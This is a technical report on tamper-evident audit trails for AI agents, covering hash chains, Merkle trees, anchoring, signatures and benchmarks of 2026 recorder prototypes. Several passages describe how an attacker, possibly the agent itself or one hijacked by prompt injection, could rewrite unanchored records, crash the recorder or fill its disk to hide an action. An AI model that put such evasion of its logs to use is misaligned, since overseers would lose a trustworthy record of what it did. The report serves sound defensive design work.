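# Cryptographic audit trails for AI agents: the costs in latency, storage, privacy and incompatible standards

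## What a cryptographic audit trail for an AI agent is

A cryptographic audit trail for an AI agent is a log of the agent's actions in which short fingerprints of the data link the records, so that changing a record later creates a mismatch that a checker can detect. An agent here is a language model that uses tools to run shell commands, edit files, call outside services and sometimes delegate work to other agents. The model produces only text. A program around it, called the harness, finds the tool calls in that text, runs them and returns the results to the model. The harness usually writes the log too.

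Most such logs are plain files or database tables, so the operator can change or delete a line without leaving any sign of it in the file. That hardly matters while the operator is the only reader. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), which describes a prototype of a tamper-evident recorder, points out that the tracing tools agent developers commonly use, such as OpenTelemetry and LangSmith, fit this case. These tools help a cooperative operator debug failures, and the same party produces and reads the data.

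Other readers have reason to want more. If a coding agent deletes a customer's production database, the customer will ask which command ran, which guardrail evaluated it and whether a person approved it, but the company that may have to pay for the damage holds the log. An investigator tracing a prompt injection (an instruction planted in a document, which the agent reads and obeys) has to establish what the agent had read before each harmful step. If one firm's agent delegates a task to another firm's and the firms disagree over who authorized what, each has its own log and no reason to trust the other's. Regulators also have an interest, since the European Union's AI Act calls for automatic logs in high-risk systems. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) adds people who run agents on their own computers. No provider keeps a log for them, so they have to record whatever they may later want to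 prove.

The aim of an audit trail is to show that an agent's recorded behavior truthfully represents its actual behavior, according to *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. Cryptography can show that nobody changed the records after the recorder wrote them (integrity), but that does not show that every action reached the recorder (completeness).

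### From a tool call to a record

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), another IETF draft, proposes a common log format and gives the example of a payment agent that must check a payee against a sanctions list before transferring £500. The model proposes a call to a screening tool, with the payee's details as arguments. The harness, or a gateway between the agent and its tools, intercepts the call and collects the details of the event. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, these are the proposed action, the verdicts of any policy checks, any human approval, the command as it actually ran, its effects, and the origin of the context, the code and any delegated authority. They deliberately leave out the model's reasoning because it varies between providers and versions, and some providers may forbid logging it.

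The timing of the record also matters, because an entry the harness writes after an action cannot show that a policy check had to pass before the action could run. Sharif therefore requires the recorder to log a denial before the denied action would have run. For high-risk systems, Sharif also asks for two records of any action that changes something outside the agent, one of the authorization beforehand and one of the result afterward.

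Next the harness turns the event into bytes. Two programs can write the same data as different bytes, for example by ordering the fields differently or writing 500 as 500.0. Canonical serialization prevents this by allowing only one way to write the data. Sharif prescribes a canonical form for JSON, the common text format for structured data, while Bindschaedler and colleagues prefer CBOR, a binary format, with fixed ordering and number encoding. Either works, but the same event serialized both ways produces two unrelated fingerprints.

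The fingerprint is a hash. A hash function, usually SHA-256, turns data of any length into a string of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for SHA-256. The same input always gives the same output, and changing one character gives an entirely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, or to compute an unknown input from its hash. The harness hashes the payload, the full content of the event (prompts, arguments, tool outputs), and stores it separately, often encrypted. The log itself holds only a small record with an identifier, a sequence number, a time, perhaps the tool's name, and the payload's hash.

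The record also contains the hash of the record before it, which makes the log a hash chain:

prev_hash(N) = SHA-256(canonical(record N−1))

Each record after the first contains the hash of the record before it, so the newest hash depends on every earlier record and on their order.

But hashing needs no secret, so anyone who can write to the file can compute fresh hashes for it. A digital signature prevents this kind of forgery if the recorder signs the hash of each record with a private key and keeps that key safe. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can produce a valid one without the private key. In Sharif's format, the signature is optional and adds 64 bytes before encoding. It covers the whole record except the signature field, and the next record's prev_hash also covers the signature, so nobody can remove it later without detection.

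### Three records and one edit

The start of the payment agent's session produces three records. The letters stand for 32-byte hashes. A checker computes the last column, which is not stored in the record.

| Record | Event | Payload hash | prev_hash | Hash of the whole record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The session starts | p1 | none | h1 |
| 2 | The agent calls the sanctions-screening tool | p2 | h1 | h2 |
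| 3 | The tool answers "clear" | p3 | h2 | h3 |

Suppose someone later replaces p2 in record 2 with the hash of other arguments, to make it look as if the agent had screened a different payee. A checker starts with record 1, which passes because it has no predecessor. Record 2 passes because its prev_hash is still h1, the hash of record 1. The checker then hashes the altered record 2 and gets a new value, h2′, which doesn't match the prev_hash in record 3, h2. The check therefore fails at record 3, although the edit was in record 2. If the recorder signs its records, the signature on record 2 fails too.

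If the intruder had changed the stored arguments but not the record, every link in the chain would still be valid. To detect the change, someone would have to fetch the payload, hash it and compare the result with p2.

A more careful intruder also writes h2′ into record 3, which makes the whole chain consistent again. A computer can repair a thousand later records in the same way in moments. The last record is the easiest to alter because no later record holds its hash. To stop him, the records must be signed with a key he does not have, or a copy of some later hash must be kept where he cannot reach it. The signing key is often on the machine he has broken into, so serious designs rely on the outside copy.

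### Trees, anchors and witnesses

Sending every hash to an outside party would be slow and wasteful. Instead the recorder collects a batch of records, called an epoch, and computes one hash that commits to all of them. It does so with a Merkle tree. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give the standard construction, in which ‖ means joining two strings of bytes:

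leaf = H(0x00 ‖ record)

node = H(0x01 ‖ left child ‖ right child)

The recorder hashes each record into a leaf, hashes neighboring leaves in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains, the root. The differing first bytes prevent anyone from passing off an inner node as a record. For the payment agent's three records, with leaves L1, L2 and L3, the root is H(0x01 ‖ H(0x01 ‖ L1 ‖ L2) ‖ L3). An edit to record 2 changes L2, then the node above it, then the root. (Details vary. Bindschaedler and colleagues duplicate the last leaf when the number of records is not a power of two, so their recorder would put the same three records under a different root.)

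The tree allows a short proof that a single record belongs to the log. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, an explainer for developers, works through a tree of this shape. To check record 2, a verifier hashes it to get L2, gets L1 and L3 from the log, recomputes the root from all three and compares it with the root she already trusts. L1 and L3 are the inclusion proof, and she never has to see the other two records. For n records the proof needs about log₂ n hashes. Zhang reports 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 entries, which is fourteen hashes of 32 bytes. For long logs, the proof is much smaller than a chain's. In 2009 Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* put the chain's proof at up to 800 MB for a log of 80 million events, against 3 KB for their tree.

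Zhang accordingly leaves out the links between single records and relies on the tree alone. Bindschaedler and colleagues keep both, and also chain the epochs to one another. If M_t is the Merkle root of epoch t, they compute

R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})

and treat R_t as the value to publish. Anyone who removes a whole epoch leaves the next one pointing at a root that no longer exists.

Publishing that value is called anchoring. The recorder deposits the root with a party or public ledger that the operator does not control. This can be a timestamping authority, which signs the hash and the time without seeing the underlying data; a transparency log, which is an append-only Merkle log that outsiders can check; or a public blockchain. In the blockchain version by Bindschaedler and colleagues, an anchor stores only the 32-byte root and a pointer to the previous one. They think a hash chain on write-once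 storage is enough for internal audits, and that two parties who have agreed on an auditor may do better with a timestamping authority or a transparency log. The blockchain is worth the expense when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral third party beforehand. None of these options preserves the log's content, so if the operator loses the payloads, the anchor shows only that a log existed.

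If the recorder in the example had anchored the root before the intruder arrived, the intruder could still rewrite record 2, repair record 3, rebuild the tree and, with a stolen key, sign everything. But the new root would not match the anchored one.

A dishonest log operator can also keep two versions of the log and show each to a different reader. Each version is internally consistent, so neither reader finds anything wrong. Laurie and colleagues concede that a log could evade their auditing this way, but their document does not specify a remedy. Outsiders can detect the deception by keeping the roots they have seen and comparing them. A witness does this on behalf of others. It remembers the last root, demands a consistency proof (a few hashes showing that the new tree contains the old one unchanged) and adds its own signature to the new root. The IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026)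 builds such cosignatures into website certificates. Crosby and Wallach's scheme requires at least one incorruptible auditor and a steady exchange of roots among the auditors. They warn that nobody will detect tampering if nobody examines the log.

### The boundary at the moment of compromise

These techniques protect only the log entries that a machine writes before an attacker takes it over. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) showed how to prevent the attacker from reading those entries, or from changing or destroying them unnoticed. Entries written after the takeover have no protection, a limit that designers of agent logs still work with. An earlier conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, explains that the attacker can then make the machine write whatever he wants.

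Schneier and Kelsey's method changes the key after every entry. The logging machine and a trusted computer elsewhere share a starting key A₀. The machine authenticates entry j with key A_j, then computes the next key as A_{j+1} = H(A_j) and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in after entry t finds only A_{t+1} and cannot reverse the hash to recover earlier keys, so he cannot forge earlier entries. He can delete entries, but the trusted computer can derive every key from A₀ and detects the gap when the two machines next communicate. Schneier and Kelsey add that no cryptographic method can prevent the deletion itself, which requires hardware that cannot overwrite data, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. They also note that the problem disappears if the machine has a fast and reliable line to the trusted computer and can send each entry as it writes it.

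Anchoring is a middle ground between those two situations. Until the recorder anchors an epoch, an intruder on the machine can rewrite that epoch without leaving a mismatch. This interval is called the compromise window. If an agent acts once a second and the recorder anchors every hundred events, the window lasts up to a hundred seconds.

This boundary is a problem for agents because the intruder may be the agent itself, or someone steering it through a prompt injection, and the agent may have a shell on the machine where the harness keeps the log. The usual answer is to stop the agent from writing its own log. *AGTP-LOG* (2026), another IETF draft, has the platform that runs the log sign the entries with a key that the recorded agent does not control. Sharif lets an agent log its own actions at the lowest trust levels and recommends a separate recording component at higher ones. Zhang trusts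 a small kernel to do the recording and assumes the agent may do anything. Someone with full administrator rights can still stop that kernel, edit the stored events and rebuild the tree, and Zhang excludes this attack from the threat model. On a personal computer, the person with those rights is normally the owner. The trail may satisfy her, but a stranger has little reason to accept it until someone other than the owner holds a root of the tree.

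### Certificate Transparency as the precedent

The web's certificate system already uses this machinery at a very large scale. Browsers check that a website is genuine using certificates issued by companies called certificate authorities. In 2011 intruders compromised one of these companies, DigiNotar, and issued fraudulent certificates. Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public Merkle logs of issued certificates. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp. If the certificate is later missing from the log, the timestamp is evidence against the log's operator. Website owners watch the logs for certificates they didn't request. Google started its first log in 2013, Chrome has required logging for all newly issued certificates since 2018, and the logs now cover billions of certificates.

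Laurie and colleagues remark that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. The cryptography works for agents too, but two conditions that help certificate logging apply less well to them. First, a browser can refuse a certificate that lacks proof of logging, which pushes issuers to log everything, whereas a database or shell ordinarily runs an agent's command without checking whether it was logged. Second, certificates are public documents, while an agent's prompts and files are mostly not public.

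Keeping such a trail for an agent raises four problems. Serializing, hashing and signing add time to every action, and waiting for an outside party to accept an anchor takes far longer. Long-running agents produce thousands of events, and the records and payloads accumulate for as long as the operator has to keep them. The payloads contain prompts, file contents and personal data, and the hashes and metadata can still reveal information after the payloads are deleted. Recorders have no common format, so a verifier built for one recorder's fields, byte encoding and hash tree cannot check another's trail.

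## What the cryptography costs by calculation

Hashes and signatures have fixed sizes, so anyone can calculate much of an audit trail's overhead before running a benchmark. The added bytes are a minor problem if the recorder processes records in batches. But batching delays protection, leaving each record exposed until its batch closes. Keeping every record in one order also adds delay, because all records must pass through a single queue.

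### Proof sizes for chains and trees

Adding a record to a hash chain takes one hash, however long the chain is. Building a Merkle tree once over n records takes just under two hashes per record, because the tree has n leaves and n − 1 inner nodes. A logger that publishes a new root after every record, as Crosby and Wallach's does, also recomputes the path to the root each time, which takes up to about log₂ n more hashes.

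Checking a record is where the two structures part ways. In a chain, a verifier who trusts only the newest hash must recompute every link between the record in question and the end. For a record picked at random, that means half the log on average. In a tree she needs one hash per level:

proof size = 32 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ bytes

The brackets mean rounding up. For the 10,000 entries in Zhang's log, log₂ n is about 13.3, which rounds up to 14 hashes. A log 100 times as long needs 20 hashes.

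| Records in the log | Hashes in a tree proof | Size of the tree proof | Average size of a chain proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14 | 448 bytes | 160 KB |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 640 bytes | 16 MB |
| 80,000,000 | 27 | 864 bytes | 1.28 GB |

The last column counts 32 bytes for each later record, which is a low estimate for the chain. When prev_hash is inside the record, as in the payment agent's log, the verifier needs the later records themselves, which are larger than a hash.

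Crosby and Wallach's figures for 80 million events, about 3 KB against 800 MB, differ from the bottom row because they are based on SHA-1, an older hash function. Its outputs are 20 bytes each, so 40 million of them take up 800 MB. The tree proof is longer than 864 bytes because it includes the paths from both the event and the newest entry to the root, which can take 54 nodes. Each node also carries 20 bytes of searchable attributes, such as the time range of the events below it. At 40 bytes each, the nodes take up to 2,160 bytes, and the event's text and the encoding presumably make up the rest.

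How much this matters depends on who does the checking. Fully checking the chain for a run of 1,000 actions takes about a thousand hashes, and an auditor who receives the whole run doesn't need short proofs. Crosby and Wallach accept chains for low volumes, or where every auditor already receives every event. The tree is useful when an auditor should see only three records out of a million, or returns repeatedly to a growing log. With a chain, each return visit has to cover every record added since the last visit, so the extra checking soon outweighs the computation avoided when appending.

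Epochs shorten the proof further. A tree over 100 records has seven levels, so the verifier needs seven hashes, plus the previous epoch's root to compute R_t from M_t. These eight hashes take 256 bytes, no matter how long the whole log is. Eight hashes are enough only if the recorder anchored R_t itself. If it anchors every tenth epoch root to save fees, the verifier may also need the Merkle roots of up to nine later epochs, which add up to 288 bytes.

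### Signing every action or every batch

Signatures are larger than hashes and take much longer to compute. Ed25519, a widely used scheme based on elliptic curves, produces 64-byte signatures. ML-DSA is a newer scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard*, published by the US standards agency NIST, lists ML-DSA signatures of 2,420, 3,309 and 4,627 bytes, from the weakest version to the strongest. The middle version, ML-DSA-65, has signatures about 52 times the size of Ed25519's.

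The recorder does not have to sign every record. One signature on the Merkle root of a batch covers everything below it. For a run of 1,000 actions the sums are:

| | Ed25519 | ML-DSA-65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 signatures, one per action | 64,000 bytes | 3,309,000 bytes |
| 10 signatures, one per 100 actions | 640 bytes | 33,090 bytes |
| Proof attached to one receipt, if signed singly | 64 bytes | 3,309 bytes |
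| Proof attached to one receipt, from a batch of 100 | 288 bytes | 3,533 bytes |

So a recorder that signs in batches can switch to post-quantum signatures and still store about half as many signature bytes as one that signs each action with Ed25519. But a receipt that someone can check on its own must carry the batch's signature and seven hashes, which makes it slightly larger than a receipt with its own signature (lower half of the table). An operator who hands out all 1,000 receipts separately sends about 3.5 MB of post-quantum proofs even with batching.

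Either way, the recorder does less computation, since it signs ten times instead of a thousand. In Crosby and Wallach's prototype, signing took 83% of the processor time spent on each new event. The prototype could log 1,750 events a second when it signed every one, and they estimated 17,000 if it signed one in sixteen. These rates are out of date because they used 2009 hardware and a signature scheme from that period, but signing still takes the most computation in designs like this.

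ML-DSA signing time varies because the signer computes a candidate signature, discards it if it would leak information about the private key, and tries again. NIST gives an expected 5.1 tries for ML-DSA-65. If the tries are independent, about one signature in nine needs more than ten. In a run of 1,000 actions, an agent that waits for a signature after every action would have more than a hundred of these longer delays. It would have about one if the recorder signed only after every hundredth action.

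Batching leaves records unsigned until the batch is complete. If the recorder crashes after the 60th action of a batch, those 60 records have no signature, and an intruder who can write to the log but cannot reach the signing key could rewrite them. Individual signatures would have prevented this. The delay is also a problem for anyone who needs proof immediately, such as a bank that wants a signed authorization before it releases a payment and cannot wait for the agent to take 99 more actions.

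A recorder can reasonably sign entries immediately when another party must check them on the spot, and batch the rest. Crosby and Wallach suggest varying the batch size with the load, so that a logger signs every entry when the load is light and fewer of them when it is heavy.

### Signatures that have to last for years

A dispute over an agent's actions may reach a court long after the run, when the signatures may no longer prove anything. IETF's *ML-DSA Security Considerations* (2026) explains that a sufficiently large quantum computer could forge signatures for any vulnerable public key that people still trust. An adversary can collect encrypted data now and decrypt it later, but a forger gains nothing until such a computer exists. Once it does, the forger can create a record dated 2026 with a valid Ed25519 signature, and nobody could tell it from a genuine one by the signature alone.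 Known quantum attacks threaten SHA-256 far less, so the hash chains and trees can stay as they are.

Quantum computers may not be the only danger. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA. They did not name the affected algorithms, so an operator who signs with Ed25519 cannot tell from the statement whether it is one of them. Both companies now plan to migrate their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. This may change little for a trail that the operator deletes after a few months, but it is a good reason not to rely on Ed25519 alone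 for one that must still be trustworthy in 2036.

There is some doubt about ML-DSA's security too. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, for some of the mathematical problems behind ML-DSA. At the key sizes in use today, the algorithm is far slower than existing attacks, but Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in this family of problems, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). In July, researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, another post-quantum signature scheme, as Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes. No production system was using HAWK.

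A panel of independent cryptographers reviewed the November result and recommended continuing the move to post-quantum schemes. It advised choosing the highest security level an application can support and combining schemes built on different mathematics, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. For an audit trail, that could mean pairing an ML-DSA-87 signature with an Ed25519 signature, for a total of 4,691 bytes. Signing each of 1,000 actions this way takes 4.7 MB. Signing every hundredth action takes about 47 KB, which is less than 1,000 Ed25519 signatures alone would take. US agencies must move their most valuable systems to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

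The alternative is to keep the small signatures and protect them with renewed timestamps. While Ed25519 is still sound, the operator computes one root over the archived records and their signatures and has a timestamping authority sign it with a stronger scheme. Someone who later learns to forge Ed25519 signatures can produce a backdated record, but cannot place it under a root that an outsider stamped years earlier. A single new signature protects the whole archive, and the operator repeats the step whenever the latest scheme begins to look weak. Each renewal has to happen before the old scheme fails. OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted access to their findings, with good reason, so the operator has to guess how much time is left and is safer renewing early.

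### The compromise window

Anchoring has the same trade-off as signing in batches, with more at stake, because it protects records even from an intruder who has the signing key. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate how long a record may wait for that protection as

compromise window = epoch size × mean interval between events

At one event a second, an epoch of ten events gives a window of ten seconds, and an epoch of 1,000 events gives a window of nearly 17 minutes. A log of 100,000 events needs 10,000 anchors with the short epochs and 100 with the long ones. Making the window one tenth as long therefore requires ten times as many anchors, and any fee applies to each anchor.

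The formula works well for an agent that acts at a steady rate. If the agent acts every four seconds and the recorder anchors every hundred events, the window is 400 seconds, or just under seven minutes. The wait for anchoring ranges from almost nothing for the newest record in the epoch to the full window for the oldest. An intruder who arrives at a random moment can still rewrite about the last fifty records, which probably include the traces of how the intruder got in.

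Real agents act less regularly, and Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that bursts shift the window. Suppose an agent takes 150 actions in ten minutes, again one every four seconds, and then waits eight hours for a person to approve the next step. The mean interval, including the wait, is 196 seconds, so the formula gives a window of about five and a half hours, which isn't close to the actual exposure of any record. The first hundred records reach their anchor within seven minutes. The other fifty, which show what the agent did just before it asked for approval, stay exposed throughout the eight-hour wait because their epoch is only half full.

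The recorder can fix this with a timer, closing the epoch after a hundred events or sixty seconds, whichever comes first. This removes the overnight exposure and takes about ten anchors during the burst and none while the agent waits. The steady agent needs nearly seven times as many anchors as before, one every minute instead of one every 400 seconds.

Even with a timer, the window includes the time the anchoring service takes to accept a root. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the agent keeps working when the blockchain is unreachable, and the window grows until the connection returns. An operator might also delay an anchor on purpose to gain time to edit records. They propose that an outsider monitor how regularly the anchors arrive. But if epochs close only when they are full, the outsider cannot distinguish a dishonest delay from an idle agent. Anchoring at fixed times,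 even when an epoch is empty, would make the difference visible, but it would mean paying for anchors that protect no records.

### Why everything passes through one writer

Record N contains the hash of record N − 1, so a writer can't finish it until record N − 1 is final. If an agent starts three tool calls at once and two return together, one result has to wait to be recorded. If two writers extended the same record, the chain would split into two branches, each with valid links. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore send all completed calls through a single writer. Zhang also uses a single writer, but with a Merkle log instead of a chain, because the log's entries need an agreed order too. Zhang notes that more than one writer would require a consensus protocol, in which the writers exchange messages to agree on each next entry.

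A single writer limits the throughput of the whole system. If it needs one millisecond per record, it can handle at most 1,000 records a second, however many processors the machine has. Two hundred sub-agents that each produce two records a second would use 40% of that capacity. If fifty of them finish a step at the same instant, the last one waits fifty milliseconds. That delay is tolerable next to the seconds a language model usually takes, but the wait grows quickly if the writer also hashes large files or waits for a remote disk.

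Only the numbering and linking have to happen in sequence, so most of the computation can happen outside that step. Other processors can hash and encrypt the payloads before the small record joins the queue. Signatures can follow later because, as Crosby and Wallach point out, no signature in their log depends on another.

The log lists events in the order they reached the recorder, which can mislead. A verifier who sees a file read at position 41 and a database write at position 42 may conclude that the read led to the write, when the agent had started both at once. Bindschaedler and colleagues mark such events as concurrent with a shared tag, which is reliable only if the harness correctly reports what it started together.

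Giving each agent its own chain removes the queue, but the agents' records then have no common order. Suppose a main agent delegates to two sub-agents, one of which deletes old customer entries while the other counts the customers for a report. Both chains are valid, but neither shows whether the count came before or after the deletion. Timestamps from two machines are weak evidence when the events are a fraction of a second apart. A missing chain is also harder to notice than a missing record, because deleting one sub-agent's entire log doesn't break the other's chain.

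Links between the chains restore part of this. In the format by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the record of a delegated task includes the hash of the event in the requesting agent's log that caused it. This proves that the sub-agent's record came after the request. If the main agent also records the last hash of the sub-agent's chain when the work comes back, the sub-agent's whole log is fixed between the request and the return, and removing it would leave a hash in the main agent's log that matches no record. The order of the deletion and the count is still unknown, because both happened between the request and the return. More frequent links would narrow that interval. Crosby and Wallach considered occasionally linking separate logs in this way, but left the design to future work.

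### When the recorder fails

Eventually the disk fills up or the recording process crashes while the agent is working on a task. The harness can then stop the agent or let it continue without a record.

Stopping the agent whenever the recorder fails keeps the trail complete, but it also means that a recorder failure halts everything. A recorder that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 86 seconds a day. If the agent halts between debiting one account and crediting another, it may do more damage than an unrecorded action would. Anyone who can crash the recorder can also stop the business that depends on the agent.

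If an agent that acts every four seconds continues, about 22 of its actions will be missing from the record of those 86 seconds. An accidental failure would mostly lose routine actions. But an attacker would crash the recorder just before the action he wants to hide, and a prompt injection could make the agent itself fill the disk. This is the worse outcome for a trail meant to settle disputes, because the missing records would be the ones needed to settle them.

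The published designs do not fully specify what happens when logging fails. The rule by Bindschaedler and colleagues that work continues during an outage applies to the anchoring service, not the recorder. In Zhang's design, the agent runs commands itself and submits the results to the kernel afterward. If any step of the kernel's procedure then fails, the kernel returns an error, but the command has already taken effect and the log has no entry for it.

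For stopping to be effective, the harness has to write a record before the action and wait until it is safely on disk. Sharif's rule does this by requiring two records for each consequential action, one for the authorization and one for the result, which doubles the number of records for those actions. If the recorder fails between the two, the log ends with an authorization that has no result, so an investigator knows which action to look into. The harness could apply the strict rule only to actions that change something outside the agent, and let the agent keep reading files and searching while the recorder restarts. The log would then miss what the agent reads during the outage, which may include an injected instruction that explains its next action.

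## Benchmarks of latency and anchoring fees

Several developers of audit trails timed their own prototypes in 2026. Recording one action on the agent's own machine took between about 20 microseconds (millionths of a second) and 1.3 milliseconds. A language model usually needs seconds to choose the action, so most agents would run no slower. Delays are longer when the recorder closes an epoch, when the log grows, or when the recorder has to wait for another computer. The benchmarks don't include the wait for another computer. Fees for anchoring the same log on a blockchain vary far more than the delays, from a few dollars to many thousands.

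### One recorder, layer by layer

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured their Agent Flight Recorder with one layer added at a time. They ran the Python prototype on a single Apple computer and fed it up to 10,000 artificial tool calls of eight kinds, including file edits, shell commands, approvals and delegations. About 15% of the calls ran concurrently. They repeated each test 30 times with different random seeds. These are the times per event for 10,000 events, where 99% of events took no longer than the 99th percentile:

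| Configuration | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 26.2 µs | 30.7 µs |
| Structured events in CBOR | 6.0 µs | 8.2 µs | 10.0 µs |
| The same with a hash chain | 48.2 µs | 57.2 µs | 76.8 µs |
| The same with a Merkle tree for every 100 events | 48.8 µs | 60.8 µs | 4,068 µs |
| The same with a signed anchor transaction for every tree | 47.6 µs | 60.2 µs | 30,021 µs |

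The second configuration is faster than the first because Python's standard JSON encoder is slow on nested data. The hash chain adds 42 microseconds, which Bindschaedler and colleagues attribute to hashing and bookkeeping for the links. A compiled library hashes a record of about 500 bytes in a microsecond or two, so most of the 42 microseconds is probably Python bookkeeping, which faster code could reduce. The last three medians differ only by noise.

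The full system takes 48 microseconds in total to record an event, although the paper describes this as the time the system "adds". A plain log already takes 20 microseconds, so for an operator who keeps one anyway, tamper evidence adds about 27 microseconds.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed 38 events from five real runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent. The real events had fewer fields to fill in, so everything ran faster. Plain logging took 2.4 microseconds, and the full recorder took about 14 microseconds longer. Compared with the artificial test, the added time was half as long, but the full recorder took about seven times as long as plain logging, up from 2.3 times.

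Ratios like these depend heavily on the baseline. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small Python library that keeps a hash chain without signatures or anchors. The library takes 22.4 microseconds per event, 93 times as long as its baseline of adding an item to a list in memory, yet less than half as long as the Flight Recorder. Nakrani reports the best of several repetitions, though, so the figure somewhat understates the typical time.

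### The pause at the hundredth event

The medians do not reflect the pause at every hundredth event, when an epoch is full. The Flight Recorder then stops to build a Merkle tree, which takes about 4 milliseconds. With anchoring switched on, it also prepares and signs a blockchain transaction, and the pause grows to about 30 milliseconds. Sending the transaction would take longer still, but the test did not include the network.

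These pauses affect only one event in a hundred but take up most of the recorder's time. Ninety-nine ordinary events take 4.7 milliseconds in total and the hundredth takes 30, so the average is 0.35 milliseconds per event, seven times the median. At that average, a single writer could handle about 2,900 events a second, compared with 21,000 if every event took the median time.

The pause shows up in the 99th percentile only because each epoch contains 100 events. With epochs of 1,000, just one event in a thousand would trigger a pause. The pause would be longer, since the tree would be ten times as large, but the 99th percentile would look normal. The longest delay, or the time it takes to seal an epoch, is therefore a better measure for comparing recorders.

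A better implementation could avoid most of the pause by having a second process build the tree and sign the transaction while the writer continues. Bindschaedler and colleagues expect a production system to submit the transaction in the background.

### Recorders that save to a database

Zhang wrote the PunkGo kernel in Rust, which usually runs much faster than Python, but it still takes 0.7 milliseconds to record an action that only reads something and about 1.3 milliseconds for one that creates, changes or runs something. Zhang timed 200 actions of each kind on a desktop computer with a recent Intel processor and a fast solid-state drive. Each measurement covered everything from the permission check to the finished receipt, including saving the event to a database and updating the Merkle tree. Storage took most of the time. The slowest action took 15 milliseconds.

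In a separate five-second test, PunkGo recorded 390 to 450 actions a second. The first test's 1.3 milliseconds per action suggests a rate of nearly 800. The second test was probably slower because its log was longer. PunkGo loads the tree's existing hashes from storage whenever it adds an entry, so each addition takes longer than the one before. The first test ended after about 220 entries and the second after about 2,000. Together, the results imply roughly 1.5 microseconds of extra delay for each entry already in the log. At that rate, recording an action would take about 16 milliseconds once the log holds 10,000 entries, a size it would reach in five days if a user's agents took 2,000 actions a day.

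PunkGo also takes longer to generate inclusion proofs as the log grows. It needs 1.4 milliseconds for a log of 1,000 entries and 19 milliseconds for a log of 10,000, even though the longer proof contains only fourteen hashes. Zhang tried to test a log of 100,000 entries but gave up because filling it took too long. The slowdown comes from the prototype, which loads more hashes than it needs, and not from Merkle trees. If PunkGo loaded only the necessary hashes, the time would barely grow with the log, and Zhang names this change as the most important improvement.

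Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, tested another Rust recorder, which signs each record, adds it to a hash chain and saves it to a database. In isolation, these steps took 448 microseconds on an Apple M2. Zhou then tested the recorder in a working pipeline, where a coordinating agent and four specialists made real calls to Claude models to research, analyze, write and review a text. Over 90 runs with seven recorded tool calls each, saving a record took 1.3 milliseconds on average, almost three times as long as in isolation. Part of the difference may come from calling the Rust recorder from Python.

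The increase made no practical difference. Zhou's permission checks and records took a total of 10 milliseconds in a run of about 60 seconds, or less than 0.02%. This measurement is stronger evidence than the isolated timings because the agents were doing actual work.

### Signatures, encryption and permission checks

In some designs, the service that receives an agent's call writes the record, instead of the agent's side. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes one such protocol, Sello, in which the service writes a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs it and submits it to a public log. On an Apple M2 laptop running JavaScript, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds, and 1.5 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. Verifying one took the owner 0.28 milliseconds. At these speeds, a service that handles 1,000 calls a second would use 45% of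 one processor core to create receipts, and an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about half a minute. These times include no network delay, because a program on the same laptop stood in for the public log.

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, describe a system in which every tool call carries a signature and the tool's side verifies it before running anything. On an ordinary eight-core machine, signing took about 102 microseconds, verifying 89, and extending the hash chain less than 15. Fetching a call's policy took 5 to 300 microseconds, depending on where the operator stores it. All checks together took less than one millisecond for a tool on the same machine.

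That total leaves out optional checks by a language model, such as judging whether a prompt is safe. Rajagopalan and Rao put these at 150 to 500 milliseconds, at least 780 times as long as signing and verifying combined. If an operator already runs such a check on every call, the time added by a signature is negligible.

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) report an average of 174 microseconds to handle one request with one tool call, measured over 5,000 repetitions in Python on one laptop. A second round gave about 191. Checking the caller's identity and certificate takes 151 of the 174 microseconds, while writing the signed, hash-chained log entry takes 24. Most of the reported time is therefore spent on access control, which an organization might want even without an audit trail.

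### Reasons for the spread

| Source | Language and machine | What the time includes | Time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakrani | Python, one 2.8 GHz server core | Hash chain | 22 µs |
| Nguyen and Husain | Python, laptop | Signed, hash-chained log entry | 24 µs |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Python, Apple M-series | Hash chain, with a tree and a signed transaction every 100 events | 48 µs |
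| Zhou | Rust, Apple M2 | Signed, hash-chained record saved to a database | 448 µs |
| Figuera | JavaScript, Apple M2 | Encrypted and signed receipt | 454 µs |
| Zhang | Rust, Intel desktop | Permission check, database write and Merkle tree | 665–1,274 µs |

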